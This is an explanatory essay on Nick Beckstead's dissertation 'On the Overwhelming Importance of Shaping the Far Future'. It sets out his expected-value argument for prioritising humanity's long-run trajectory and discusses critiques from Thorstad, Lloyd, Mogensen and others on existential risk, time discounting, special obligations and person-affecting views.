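# Nick Beckstead's dissertation "On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future"

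## The dissertation's claim and the argument for it

*On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* argues that what matters most about our actions, judged by how good their consequences are for the world, is how they affect the course of the next millions to trillions of years. Nick Beckstead submitted it in May 2013 as his doctoral dissertation in philosophy at Rutgers University, and the moral philosopher Larry Temkin supervised it. It builds on work by Derek Parfit and Nick Bostrom. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was much worse than the step from peace to 99%, because it could deprive humanity of a billion more years of civilisation. Bostrom concluded from the same thought that anyone moved by impersonal concern for humanity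 should mainly try to reduce the risk of such a loss.

The word "longtermism" came into use only around 2017, for views that give very great or overriding priority to effects on the far future. When Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued for such a view in their paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), they named Bostrom and Beckstead as precedents, noting that Bostrom had argued from total utilitarianism and Beckstead from somewhat broader assumptions. Beckstead went on to work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He then ran the FTX Future Fund until its team resigned in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

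### The thesis and its terms

Beckstead's Main Thesis is that, from a global perspective, what matters most in expectation is doing what is best for the long-run trajectory of our descendants. "In expectation" means measured by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 lives has an expected value of five lives, so on this measure it is better than saving four people for certain.

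Beckstead calls his reasoning the "rough future-shaping argument". In outline it runs:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If it may, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some of the things humanity could do would shape that future, in expectation, by an amount that is not ridiculously small.
4. If the future is worth that much and we can shape it by that much, the Main Thesis is true.
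5. So the Main Thesis is true.

For the third step, it is enough to make the future one millionth better in expectation. "Humanity" includes any valuable successors we may have, whatever their species. "From a global perspective" refers to priorities for the world as a whole, and the best course for a particular person could differ. Words like "important" and "best" refer only to good and bad consequences, so Beckstead leaves duties to particular people out of the argument. He also doesn't advise everyone to think constantly about the far future. Altruists may do more good by following a few simple rules, just as a trader may earn more that way than by calculating the expected return on each trade.

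Beckstead says he does not have "great confidence" in the thesis and calls the arguments for it highly speculative. He wants readers to accept that it could well be true, and that most thoughtful people give it less credence than they should.

One of Beckstead's examples, curing a child's blindness, helps explain the rest of his vocabulary. The child's better life is a proximate benefit, meaning a fairly short-run and predictable one. The child will also work, raise a family and affect other people, who affect others in turn, and these are ripple effects. Ripple effects often speed up development, meaning that the world moves slightly faster along the path it was already on. A trajectory change is a lasting change to the path itself. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later, so his invention mostly sped up development. Beckstead counts the framing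 of the US Constitution as a trajectory change because the document could easily have been different, still affects policy, and is hard to amend.

Preventing an existential catastrophe is the extreme case. Bostrom calls a risk existential if it could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or could ruin for good most of what that life might have become.

### Adding up history

A long future is not automatically a valuable one. To get from length to value, Beckstead imagines a computer program that takes in a complete possible history of the world and returns an estimate of how good that history is. The program cuts history into long periods of, say, 100 or 1,000 years, scores each period by what happens in it, and combines the scores. Four assumptions settle how:

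- *Additionality*: a period in which "standard good things" happen (people exist, have good lives and live in a well-organised society) goes better than a period in which nothing of value happens.
- *Period Independence*: by and large, what one period adds to the value of history as a whole does not depend on what happens in other periods.
- *Temporal Impartiality*: a period counts for the same whether it comes early or late in history.
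- *Risk Neutrality*: a gamble is worth exactly as much as its expected value, no more and no less.

Additionality implies that a good future century has positive value, and Temporal Impartiality implies that this value does not shrink because the century is far away. Under Period Independence, the values of separate periods add, so n periods worth v each are worth n × v together. Under Risk Neutrality, a probability p of getting all n periods is worth p × n × v.

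Period Independence is the least familiar of the four. Beckstead claims that, setting aside the effects one century has on the next, the value of a good century does not depend on the centuries around it. Some philosophers think a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse, even if both contain the same total of moment-by-moment well-being. Period Independence rules out that kind of dependence on "shape" for stretches of history.

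The argument does not require total utilitarianism, which values an outcome by summing the well-being of everyone who ever lives. It leaves the rule for scoring a single period almost entirely open. An egalitarian can mark a century down for the inequality within it, and someone who values art or knowledge for its own sake can mark it up. Either way, a trillion periods as good as ours are worth a trillion times as much as ours. The method does leave out values that span periods, such as equality between distant ages. Beckstead offers it as an approximation, and adds that some of the omitted values would favour a long future anyway, since the peaks of human achievement probably lie ahead. Much of the dissertation addresses critics of these assumptions, including those who discount later benefits or the interests of people who might never exist, and those who put a ceiling on value or distrust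 tiny probabilities.

Beckstead immediately addresses the worry that Period Independence seems to lead to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members have lives barely worth living. If a period full of barely good lives has a small positive value, the values of enough such periods seem to add up to more than the value of any period of excellent lives.

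The argument needs two further premises, and Beckstead is committed to neither. The first is that the barely good period has positive value. This can be false on critical-level utilitarianism, where each life contributes its well-being minus a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 10, a life at level 1 contributes −9, so adding more periods of such lives makes history worse, while periods of good lives still add up as before. The second premise is that small values accumulate without limit until they outweigh large ones. This is false on a lexical view, which ranks histories first by their higher goods and uses the lesser ones only to break ties. Beckstead admits that both views have implausible implications of their own. He does rule out a third response, that extra population has diminishing value from one period to the next, which covers views that rank histories by average well-being.

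### How much a small reduction in risk is worth

The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years. Nobody can know the objective chance that our descendants will last that long, but Beckstead thinks reasonable betting odds cannot be lower than 1% or higher than 99%, because either would take more certainty about the future than anyone has. He uses 1% and believes the true figure is higher. Beyond that, some stars will burn for as long as 100 trillion years. If our descendants do survive for a billion years, he gives them at least another 1% chance of settling other planetary systems and lasting the full 100 trillion. So:

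1/100 × 1/100 × 100 trillion years = 10 billion expected years

Ten billion years is 100 million centuries. If those centuries go as well on average as the past century, the future is worth 100 million times as much as that century. (Page 58 of the dissertation has 10 trillion in this calculation, a misprint; page 67 has the right figure.)

A dramatic victory over the world's present problems might make this century go twice as well as it otherwise would, a gain of one century's worth of value. Cutting the probability of extinction by one in a million would gain a millionth of 10 billion years, which is 10,000 years, or 100 centuries. That is a hundred times better, before counting ripple effects. Beckstead thinks humanity can make cuts of that size because it has probably done so already, by tracking large asteroids, scaling back nuclear arsenals and setting up disease surveillance. He does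 not calculate how much any of these reduced the risk.

Nearly all of the 10 billion expected years come from the possibility that humanity spreads to the stars. The 1% chance of a billion years on Earth contributes only 10 million. Without the stars, a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk adds ten expected years, a tenth of what doubling the value of the century would add. A great deal of work on extinction risk could still be justified if humanity stayed on Earth, but the hundredfold advantage depends on a scenario that Beckstead gives a probability of one in ten thousand.

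### If the risk stays high

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes calculations of this kind while granting expected value reasoning and even total utilitarianism. He supposes that humanity faces the same extinction risk r in every century and that each century is worth v. The expected value of the future is then v × (1 − r)/r. At a risk of 10% a century, that is the value of nine centuries, or ten if one counts the century in which extinction happens.

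Reducing the risk is then worth correspondingly less. Surviving this century secures the century itself plus, on average, nine more, for a total of 1,000 years. An absolute cut of one in a million in this century's risk is therefore worth a thousandth of a year, or just under nine hours, compared with 10,000 years in Beckstead's calculation.

| Assumption about the future | Expected length | Worth of a one-in-a-million cut |
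|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 trillion years | 10 billion years | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 100 chance of a billion years | 10 million years | 10 years |
| Constant risk of 0.1% a century | about 100,000 years | about 5 weeks |
| Constant risk of 10% a century | about 1,000 years | about 9 hours |

Assuming that future centuries will be better than this one does not justify the large figures. Thorstad considers a 20% risk per century and an action that removes a tenth of this century's risk. If every century has the same value, the action is worth a tenth of a century. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, the action is worth about four and a half centuries, which is a lot but hardly astronomical. Oddly, the more dangerous the world is, the less it is worth to make this century safer, because later dangers will probably wipe us out anyway.

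A steady 10% risk of destruction per century is incompatible with a 1% chance of humanity lasting a billion years, which requires an average risk of about one in two million per century. Beckstead recognizes this on page 71, where he says that if a long future is possible at all, it must be possible to reach a state in which the risk of destruction in any given century is extremely small. He mentions very effective surveillance technology and very effective political institutions as ways to get there, and argues elsewhere that settling many planets would make total destruction much less likely.

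So he relies on the claim that the risk is high today but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad agrees that this could restore the enormous values if the risk falls soon enough and far enough. If his 20% risk per century drops to 0.01% after two centuries, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. If the drop takes fifty centuries, the same action is worth a tenth of a century.

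Thorstad doubts that the usual reasons support such a drop. Better institutions would help, but even uniting the largest nations would make the resulting actor answerable to at most about twenty times as many people, far less than the change in incentives required. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, puts natural existential risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand, compared with a total of one in six. A designed pandemic could travel to Mars with the colonists. Thorstad concedes that a civilisation spread over many light years would be safer, but it would take many millennia to build. He leaves aside the possibility that artificial intelligence puts civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks.

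The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has answered that Thorstad needs more than doubt, because even a 1% chance that risk falls to almost nothing makes the expected value of the future vast, whatever the other 99% looks like. Beckstead's own 1% × 1% calculation has the same structure. Thorstad replied in December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, that the 1% needs justification. The hypothesis behind the largest estimates requires risk to be startlingly high today, to fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then to stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. He finds it far from obvious that this hypothesis deserves a probability near 1%, or even near one in 100,000. Chappell answered in the comments that his numbers were meant to illustrate how expected value works, and that a time of perils is much more credible than the arbitrary scenarios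 Thorstad compares it with.

If the cut in risk is one in a million, Beckstead's comparison makes it worth as much as doubling the value of the century when the chance of a 100-trillion-year future is also one in a million. He assumed a chance of one in ten thousand, the product of two 1% estimates, so his conclusion holds even if that figure is almost a hundred times too high. His support for the first 1% is thin, since "anything lower would be overconfident" could be said of many bold claims that cannot all have a 1% chance. The second is easier to accept, because a civilisation that has already survived for a billion years has presumably got its risks under control. Thorstad gives good reasons not to expect a rapid fall in risk, but much weaker ones for putting its probability below one in a million. The constant-risk model refutes those who expect both high permanent risk and an astronomical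 future, but not those who are unsure whether the risk is permanent.

Another objection challenges Beckstead's assumption that future centuries will be at least as good as this one. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites projections by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only twenty to thirty billion more people may ever be born if fertility settles at about 1.66 births per woman. Anyone who thinks a century's value depends heavily on its population would then have to rate most of Beckstead's periods far below the present one. But trends over a few decades are weak evidence about the next million years, and Beckstead needs only some chance that the decline reverses.

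### Trajectory changes or existential risk

Beckstead concludes that we should focus on trajectory changes, of which existential risk reduction is one kind among several. He does not think his argument supports Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He does call existential risk reduction potentially the most attractive way to shape the far future, partly because it works even if we know very little about what that future will be like. But extinction risk matters so much because an x% risk reduces the expected value of the future by x%, and other things can also raise or lower that value by a fraction. A lasting shift in values or social norms might make the whole future a hundredth or a millionth better without preventing any catastrophe. Averting extinction would be a bigger success,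 but the smaller change may be much easier to bring about.

Beckstead ranks speeding up development lower, since humanity could hardly gain more than a few decades that way. Ord has since given this ranking a mathematical form in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time, so the area under the curve is the value of the future. Moving the curve earlier by δt, while the end date stays fixed, adds roughly (final value − present value) × δt, which does not depend on the length of the future. Raising the whole curve by δv adds δv multiplied by the entire duration, and the value of lowering existential risk likewise grows with the value of the whole future. If faster progress also brings the end date forward, then in the simplest version of the model it reduces the value of the future.

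Speeding things up can still matter through its side effects, and Beckstead gives a deliberately crude example. Suppose the next century holds a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that this kills everyone. If getting through the century's development a year faster lowers the chance of war by a hundredth, extinction risk falls by one in 100 million, which is worth 100 expected years on his figures. He grants that someone else could produce a sum with the opposite sign. What he finds unlikely is that the effects cancel out. Ordinary good works may thus have large effects on the far future, and Beckstead leaves open whether the best strategies are targeted, such as preparing for asteroids, or very broad, such as improving education. (One of his own applications of the idea, a comparison of saving lives in rich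 and in poor countries, has proved the most contentious.)

More than a decade later, MacAskill (2025) also argued against focusing only on survival. *Better Futures* presents work on improving the futures in which we survive as a complement to avoiding catastrophe. In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) approximate the expected value of the future as the probability of surviving this century times how good the future is if we do. Suppose, for illustration, that survival has a probability of 80% and that surviving futures achieve on average 10% of what they could. Guaranteeing survival would then multiply the expected value of the future by 1.25, while making surviving futures as good as they could be would multiply it by ten. These figures are upper limits and don't measure how easy it is to improve either factor. MacAskill and Trammell conclude that the two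 deserve comparable priority.

MacAskill and Guive Assadi argued directly against Maxipok in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026). They argue that an exclusive focus on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless, with little in between, but they deny that likely futures are split this way. They also add a mechanism that Beckstead had only sketched, in which values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, and people alive now could influence what gets locked in and when.

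A commenter on the forum version of their summary, *Against Maxipok*, objects that most lock-ins with a predictable long-run effect would leave us with less than a tenth of the value we could have had. They would then count as existential catastrophes under Bostrom's own definition, which has never been limited to extinction. If that is right, following either rule would lead to much the same work. Beckstead's distinctive cases are changes that make the future only a thousandth or a millionth better, and he has the least practical advice about these. He doubts that guessing at specific examples is effective, since no one could have foreseen the lasting influence of the life of Jesus. He falls back on better education, science and political systems. Improving these may well change the trajectory, but nobody has shown how to tell in advance that a particular reform will still matter in a million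 years.

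## Priority for the present: discounting, special obligations and moral intuition

Temporal Impartiality, the assumption that a period's date makes no difference to its value, is uncontroversial among philosophers, but many economists reject it. They favour pure time discounting, which gives a benefit or harm less weight solely because it comes later, usually by a fixed percentage a year. Even a low rate removes nearly all of the far future's value. At 1.5% a year, the rate the economist William Nordhaus uses in his work on climate change, an endless succession of equally good years is worth only about 67 years like this one. A one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction is then worth about half an hour, compared with 10,000 years in Beckstead's undiscounted estimate.

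### Counting later harms for less

Beckstead takes his main counterexample from Parfit. Someone buries broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later, suffering exactly the same injury in both cases. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the extra 100 years divide the importance of the injury by 1.05^100, or about 131. It is very hard to believe that the earlier injury is over a hundred times worse.

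Other kinds of discounting are compatible with Temporal Impartiality. Economists usually work with a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption, g is the rate at which consumption grows, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the rate of pure time preference. If consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1, a pound's worth of consumption next year counts for about 2% less than a pound's worth now, even if δ is zero, because people will be richer and gain less from it. But an injured foot hurts a richer child just as much, and growth does not make it any less valuable that future people are alive and well.

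Discounting for uncertainty is also a separate matter. Nicholas Stern, Nordhaus's opponent in the climate debate, rejects pure time preference but sets δ at 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. If that risk never changes, humanity's expected future is about 1,000 years long, as in Thorstad's constant-risk model with a risk of roughly 10% a century. Beckstead already multiplies the value of the future by the probability of survival, so he can accept this discounting and dispute only whether the risk stays constant. In *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, Christian Tarsney (2017) considers the ethical and economic cases for discounting and concludes that a social discount rate is an unhelpful and misleading way to assess climate policy.

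Beckstead thinks two of economists' arguments for pure time preference are worth answering. One is the democratic argument that people care less about the distant future and governments should do what people want. He replies that this settles what a government should do once people have made up their minds, whereas he is asking what they should decide. Knowing that the government will follow the vote doesn't help a voter decide how much the child in 110 years matters.

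The other argument for discounting is that without it we would have to give up far too much, since a small improvement that lasts for ever would eventually justify any sacrifice now. Kenneth Arrow inferred that without pure time preference the optimal savings rate could be at least two thirds of income. *Summary*, Rhys Southan's digest of a paper on moral demands by the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, gives a range of 50% to 97.5% from economists' models. Beckstead answers that the argument assumes we must always do whatever is best. Anyone who finds the result too demanding should drop that assumption and limit how much morality can require of us, rather than claim, implausibly, that a child stepping on glass matters less if it happens later.

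This reply seems right as a defence of Temporal Impartiality, but it understates how hard the limit on sacrifice is to find. One familiar proposal lets people give their own interests extra weight. As Southan explains, the far future is so large that this would make no difference unless we weighed our own lives about a hundred million times as heavily as future ones. A fixed limit on sacrifice would work better, but someone would have to say what it is.

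Harry Lloyd (2021) defends pure discounting in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*. He imagines a woman shut in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. The first will kill 5,000 people in one town in five days, and the second will kill 6,000 people in another town in seventy years. Many people he has discussed the case with think she should stop the first. Lloyd's explanation is that she and a resident of the first town in five days can influence almost all the same events, while a resident of the second town in seventy years will be too late to affect anything that happens before then. He thinks this shared burden creates a special obligation, as friendship or common nationality does, and so strengthens the duty to save.

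Facing the same upcoming events seems a weak tie between strangers, since they have done nothing together and may never hear of one another.

Lloyd himself accepts that the discount must have a limit. At a constant 1.5% a year, saving one person today would take priority over saving a billion people about 1,400 years from now, and he finds any such result extremely implausible. In his view, the weight of distant people levels off above zero because we have a general duty to save anyone, whoever they are. The drawback is that priorities can reverse. Someone may rightly plan to avert a later, larger harm, then become obliged to avert an earlier, smaller one instead as it draws near.

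Lloyd's claim is about the strength of our duties and leaves open how bad the deaths are. He uses this distinction to interpret a survey by Shane Frederick, in which 64% of respondents called a death from pollution next year and one in a hundred years equally bad. When Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save a century from now to match one that saves 100 people this year, the median answer was 324. A person can consistently give both answers if they think the later deaths are just as bad but we have less of a duty to prevent them. Frederick also suspected that some respondents doubted whether the later lives would be saved. Beckstead needs only the judgement that the deaths are equally bad, because Temporal Impartiality is a claim about value.

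### What the dissertation leaves out

The dissertation does not answer the objection from special obligations, the duties we owe to particular people such as our families, compatriots or contemporaries. On page 9, Beckstead sets that question aside, along with questions about justice, who is responsible for the far future, and how much the present generation should have to sacrifice for it. He calls these good questions and says he has no quick answers. He adds that his conclusion matters to more than consequentialists, since most plausible moral theories give some weight to consequences, but he leaves open how much weight consequences should get and what they should be weighed against.

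This limits what follows from the phrase "from a global perspective". Suppose a mother can spend $10,000 on an operation for her child or give it to a project that reduces extinction risk. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* supposes, for illustration, that $10 billion could cut the risk by one in 100,000. If her gift, a millionth of that sum, has a proportional effect, it cuts the risk by one in 100 billion. If civilisation's expected future is 10 billion years, her gift adds a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, to it. Judged by its effects on the world, the donation is much better than the operation. But the dissertation does not imply that she may leave her child untreated. The same distinction between what is best and what one ought to do applies to a government that must choose between its own citizens' health and the far future of humanity.

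Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use an argument from stakes to try to get from the claim that far-future effects mostly determine how good our options are to the claim that they mostly determine what we ought to do. They argue that we ought to choose a nearly best option when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious moral prohibition applies, and our personal prerogatives (permissions to favour our own interests) are comparatively minor. They think today's most important decisions meet all three conditions. They point out that in wartime people can lose even the ordinary freedom to live with their families.

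The argument is strongest when someone has already set money aside for charity and only has to choose a cause. It has much less bearing on the mother's case. Greaves and MacAskill allow that saving one's own child may be permissible however high the stakes, but they do not discuss special obligations by name. A special obligation requires her to favour her child, whereas a prerogative only permits it, and a duty does not become minor just because something else is very valuable. The argument would also have to assume that no weighty special obligation applies, and for parents and governments that is often the point in dispute.

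In *Staking Our Future*, which answers an earlier version of the argument, Andreas Mogensen rejects the underlying principle that high enough stakes override everything else. He uses a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in which Jones is trapped in a television transmitter room, receiving painful shocks, and rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match. Many people think we should rescue him however many viewers miss the game, although enough small pleasures might add up to more value than his relief. If they are right, a great amount of value does not by itself settle what we ought to do.

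Mogensen does not think this case settles the question for the far future, where people's lives are at stake and not just an evening's entertainment. He puts more weight on the case of a woman who will have a blind child if she conceives now and a different, sighted child if she waits a year. He finds it plausible that waiting would be better but that she has no obligation to wait. If she may choose the worse option once, she may presumably do so every time, and over enough repetitions the lost value can grow without limit. Most efforts to improve the far future also change who will exist, so they too might be very good without being obligatory.

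Greaves and MacAskill reply that this argument would also count against climate policies. These policies change who will be born, and most of the expected damage from climate change falls on people who do not yet exist, yet governments clearly ought to act. I find the reply strong against the view that we owe future people nothing, but it does not show that what we owe them outweighs what we owe our families.

 

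They also concede in a footnote that their examples of duties created by tiny chances of benefit, such as voting or enlisting in the Second World War, do not involve giving up the chance to save many identified people. Choosing the far future over people who are dying now often means giving up that chance.

### Discounting for kinship

Special obligations might also justify a kind of discounting. Stern called this the only ethical argument for a positive δ that is at all persuasive, and Andreas Mogensen develops it in detail in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*. The next generation are our children, the one after that our grandchildren, and common-sense morality lets us care less about relatives as the relationship grows more distant. This does not make later people less important in themselves, just as a man who cares most about his wife does not think that other people have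 a lower moral status.

Parfit objected that we should never count our descendants for less than strangers alive today. Mogensen accepts this and suggests that the weight of future people should never fall below about 1/500. Discounting at 1.5% a year for 500 years would mean valuing one of us above 1,710 distant descendants, and so above 1,710 living strangers, which he considers excessive clan loyalty.

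Kinship also seems to give different people different discount rates. And it seems to give a donor in a rich country no reason to prefer today's poor in a distant country to those people's descendants, since both are strangers to the donor. Mogensen answers by considering everyone now alive as a group. Suppose two mothers can rescue two of three drowning people, but only by working together. Each has a child in the water, and the third person is a stranger to both. Together they have most reason to save the two children, although neither has any special reason to save the other's child. Similarly, humanity as a whole may have reason to favour the next generation, which consists of its children, over later ones. Mogensen leaves open whether humanity can have reasons as a group, and how such reasons would bind any individual.

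Applying the lowest weight to Beckstead's figures reverses the comparison. Dividing by 500 reduces the value of a one-in-a-million cut in risk from 10,000 years to 20, while doubling the value of the present century is worth 100, five times as much. A cut of five in a million would make the two equal, and a larger one would favour the future. Kinship can therefore reverse a particular comparison, but it cannot make the far future negligible, and Mogensen agrees that a large enough future population could still dominate. SJ Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, also argue that concern for future wellbeing should decline over time, partly because of special duties.

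### Lives in rich and poor countries

On page 11 of the dissertation, Beckstead illustrates how his argument could change our priorities, including among people who are alive now. He writes that saving lives in poor countries may have significantly smaller ripple effects than saving and improving lives in rich ones, because richer countries innovate more and their workers are more productive. By ordinary humanitarian standards, he says, the two are about equally important, but it now seems "more plausible" to him that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important, other things being equal. In another example, he gives less relative importance to suffering on factory farms, which he believes has very little effect on the far future.

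In this passage, Beckstead compares the effects of saving lives on the world, not the worth of the people saved, and he makes no claim about what rich countries owe to poor ones. "Other things being equal" also sets aside cost, which varies greatly in practice. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that saving a life with antimalarial bednets costs around $4,000. If saving a life in a rich country costs a hundred times as much, the ripple effects there would have to be a hundred times as valuable for the money to do as much good.

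Even with these qualifications, the reasoning is weak on the dissertation's own terms. Innovation and productivity mostly speed up development, which Beckstead ranks well below changing the world's trajectory. Innovation can also create new extinction risks, so more of it may not be better for the far future. On the preceding page, he says that nobody knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions extend or how positive they are. Given that uncertainty, a difference in national productivity is poor evidence that one life matters substantially more than another. The passage does show what happens when lives are compared by their usefulness to the future without considerations of justice to limit the comparison.

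### Moral intuitions as data

In Chapter 2, "How Could We Be So Wrong?", Beckstead argues that we should be slower than many readers will be to treat a conclusion like that as a reason to reject the theory behind it. He thinks moral philosophy is literally a problem of fitting a curve to data, with intuitions as the measurements and moral theories as the candidate curves. A scientist can always draw a wiggly line through every point, but if the measurements contain errors, a simpler line that misses a few will usually predict better. The more error we expect, the less we should rely on fit with the data and the more on background knowledge and standards such as simplicity.

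Errors do the most damage when they share a cause. Beckstead imagines a compass that is off by up to 90 degrees but errs equally often in either direction, so averaging enough readings reveals north. If a second compass is set to waver around a single reading from the first, averaging its readings only recovers that reading, including its error. Similarly, twenty variations on one thought experiment may add almost no evidence to the first if the same bias produces our reaction to all of them.

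He gives three bodies of evidence that our moral intuitions contain errors of this kind:

- *History.* Whole societies confidently accepted slavery and the subjection of women. Philosophers did little better: Aristotle defended slavery, and Kant held atrocious opinions about women.
- *Psychology.* People will pay about as much to spare 9,000 people a kidney stone as to spare 90,000. They prefer to save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 over 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. Philosophers' verdicts, like everyone else's, change with the order in which they hear the cases.
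- *Philosophy.* Some of our firmest convictions contradict one another. In one of Larry Temkin's examples, two people suffer electric shocks for nine years. Each step doubles the number of victims and shortens the shocks by a tenth, which seems to make things worse. After about 200 steps, a vast number of people suffer for less than a quarter of a second, which seems better than where we started.

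One could object that past moral errors were mostly self-serving prejudices, and so tell us little about an abstract question like the value of the far future. Beckstead thinks that neglect of future people fits this self-serving pattern remarkably well. People alive now hold power over a much larger group who cannot defend their interests, and a preference for earlier benefits serves them. Known biases also lead us to undervalue the far future, because the case for shaping it involves large numbers, small changes in probability and victims we cannot identify, and we respond too little to all of these.

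Lloyd argues against this kind of diagnosis for his bunker case. He accepts that people may discount their own future because they picture it dimly, but says that 5,000 strangers next week are no easier to picture than 6,000 strangers in seventy years. He also cites surveys in which personal impatience did not correlate with short-sighted views on public policy. This counts against one explanation of the intuition, but not against the simpler suspicion that people favour those who are alive now because they are among them.

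The same distrust should apply to Beckstead's own appeals to intuition. He warns that direct intuitions about the far future are unreliable because the subject is vast, complex and unfamiliar. Yet he dismisses strict person-affecting views, which give no weight to people who might never exist, partly because they have "obviously implausible implications" about human extinction, a subject that is just as vast and unfamiliar. Variations on the extinction case also may not provide independent evidence, because horror at the deaths of everyone now alive, or attachment to our own species, could influence our judgement of all of them.

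Beckstead has a partial defence, because if insensitivity to large numbers makes us undervalue the future, the intuition that extinction would be terrible persists despite that bias. He also allows that a counterexample can be strong when it exposes an implication that a theory's supporters never intended, and when people hold firm opinions about similar cases. The broken glass example fits these conditions well, since injuries to children are familiar and the two injuries differ only in date. Extinction fits them less well. Parfit reported that most people, unlike him, see a greater difference between peace and the death of 99% of people than between the death of 99% and the death of everyone. Beckstead has to explain away that common judgement while relying on the equally common one that extinction would be bad. The two are compatible, but the second doesn't establish how bad extinction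 would be, and certainly not that it would be a loss equivalent to 100 million centuries.

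## Do people who might never exist count for less?

If humanity died out this century, nearly all the people who would have lived during Beckstead's 10 billion expected years would never exist. A person-affecting view, as he uses the term, discounts or ignores the interests of such "extra" people. If they count for nothing, Additionality fails, because a future century adds no value just by having happy people in it. Preventing extinction would still matter to people alive now, who don't want to die and may care about what comes after them. But the value of preventing extinction would no longer grow with the length of the future, and its hundredfold advantage over doubling the value of this century would disappear.

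Chapter 4 of the dissertation defends Unrestricted Views, which give everyone the same weight.

### Who counts as "extra"

Beckstead takes four definitions of "extra" people from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius:

- *Presentism*: people who do not exist now.
- *Actualism*: people who will never actually exist.
- *Necessitarianism*: people whose existence depends on which of the available options we choose.
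- *Comparativism*: people who exist in only one of the two outcomes under comparison.

A child whom her parents will certainly have next year counts as extra under presentism but not under the other three views. Presentism also fits poorly with physics, which has no privileged present moment. When Luke Muehlhauser raised this point in the interview *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, Beckstead answered that it refutes only a very precise version of the view, since we can say roughly who is alive now without settling the physics.

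A strict view gives no weight to the interests of extra people, while a moderate view gives them reduced weight. A symmetric view treats their happiness and their misery alike. An asymmetric view never treats people whose lives are not worth living as extra, so their misery counts fully. This view fits what philosophers call the procreation asymmetry, the common belief that we have strong reason not to create a miserable child but no reason to create a happy one simply because the child would be happy.

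### Better for whom?

The main theoretical argument for person-affecting views has two premises:

1. One outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone.
2. Existing cannot be better or worse for a person than never existing.

Together, the two premises imply that adding a happy person, with no effect on anyone else, does not make the world better. The first premise has wide appeal. It explains, for instance, why many people see nothing good in making the better off worse off just to achieve equality. The second draws on an argument from John Broome. If living were better for a woman than never living, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for.

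Beckstead replies with Parfit's case of a child who would live for only a few years, in pain that nobody could wholly relieve. Broome's reasoning also works with "better" and "worse" swapped, so never existing cannot be better for this child. If nobody else is affected, creating the child is worse for no one, and by the first premise it is not worse at all. That is plainly false, so Beckstead rejects the argument. He suggests replacing the first premise with the principle that an outcome is good or bad only insofar as it is good or bad for the people in it. This keeps the idea that value depends on what happens to people, and it lets a happy life count in favour of the outcome that contains it.

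Another argument is that a miserable child is a victim of our decision to create it, whereas a happy child we never create is not a victim of anything. Beckstead replies that a happy child benefits from our decision to create it, and a miserable child we never create does not benefit. He sees no reason to consider victims but not beneficiaries.

Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, gives a more careful version of the argument from victims. Roberts grants that merely possible people matter morally, and even that a happy person who never exists has lost something. But she argues that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. It follows that, other things being equal, extinction is neither better nor worse than survival, provided no available outcome is better still for the additional people. Roberts is arguing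 against Jeff McMahan, who holds that extinction would be the worst thing that could realistically happen. She is right that he cannot just assume her principle is false. But Beckstead's question about beneficiaries remains, because a happy child does exist in the outcome where she gains, and it is unclear why her gain should not count in that outcome's favour.

Johann Frick, whose dissertation, *'Making people happy, not making happy people'* (2014), came a year after Beckstead's, has tried to supply the missing explanation. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, much as we have reason to keep the promises we make but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Creating a miserable child means failing to do what we have reason to do for anyone we create, but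 we fail no one by not having a child. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise the account but consider it more plausible than earlier ones. Frick's account does at least answer Beckstead's complaint that nothing in theory favours the asymmetry, so Beckstead's argument has to rely more on his cases.

### Strict views and extinction

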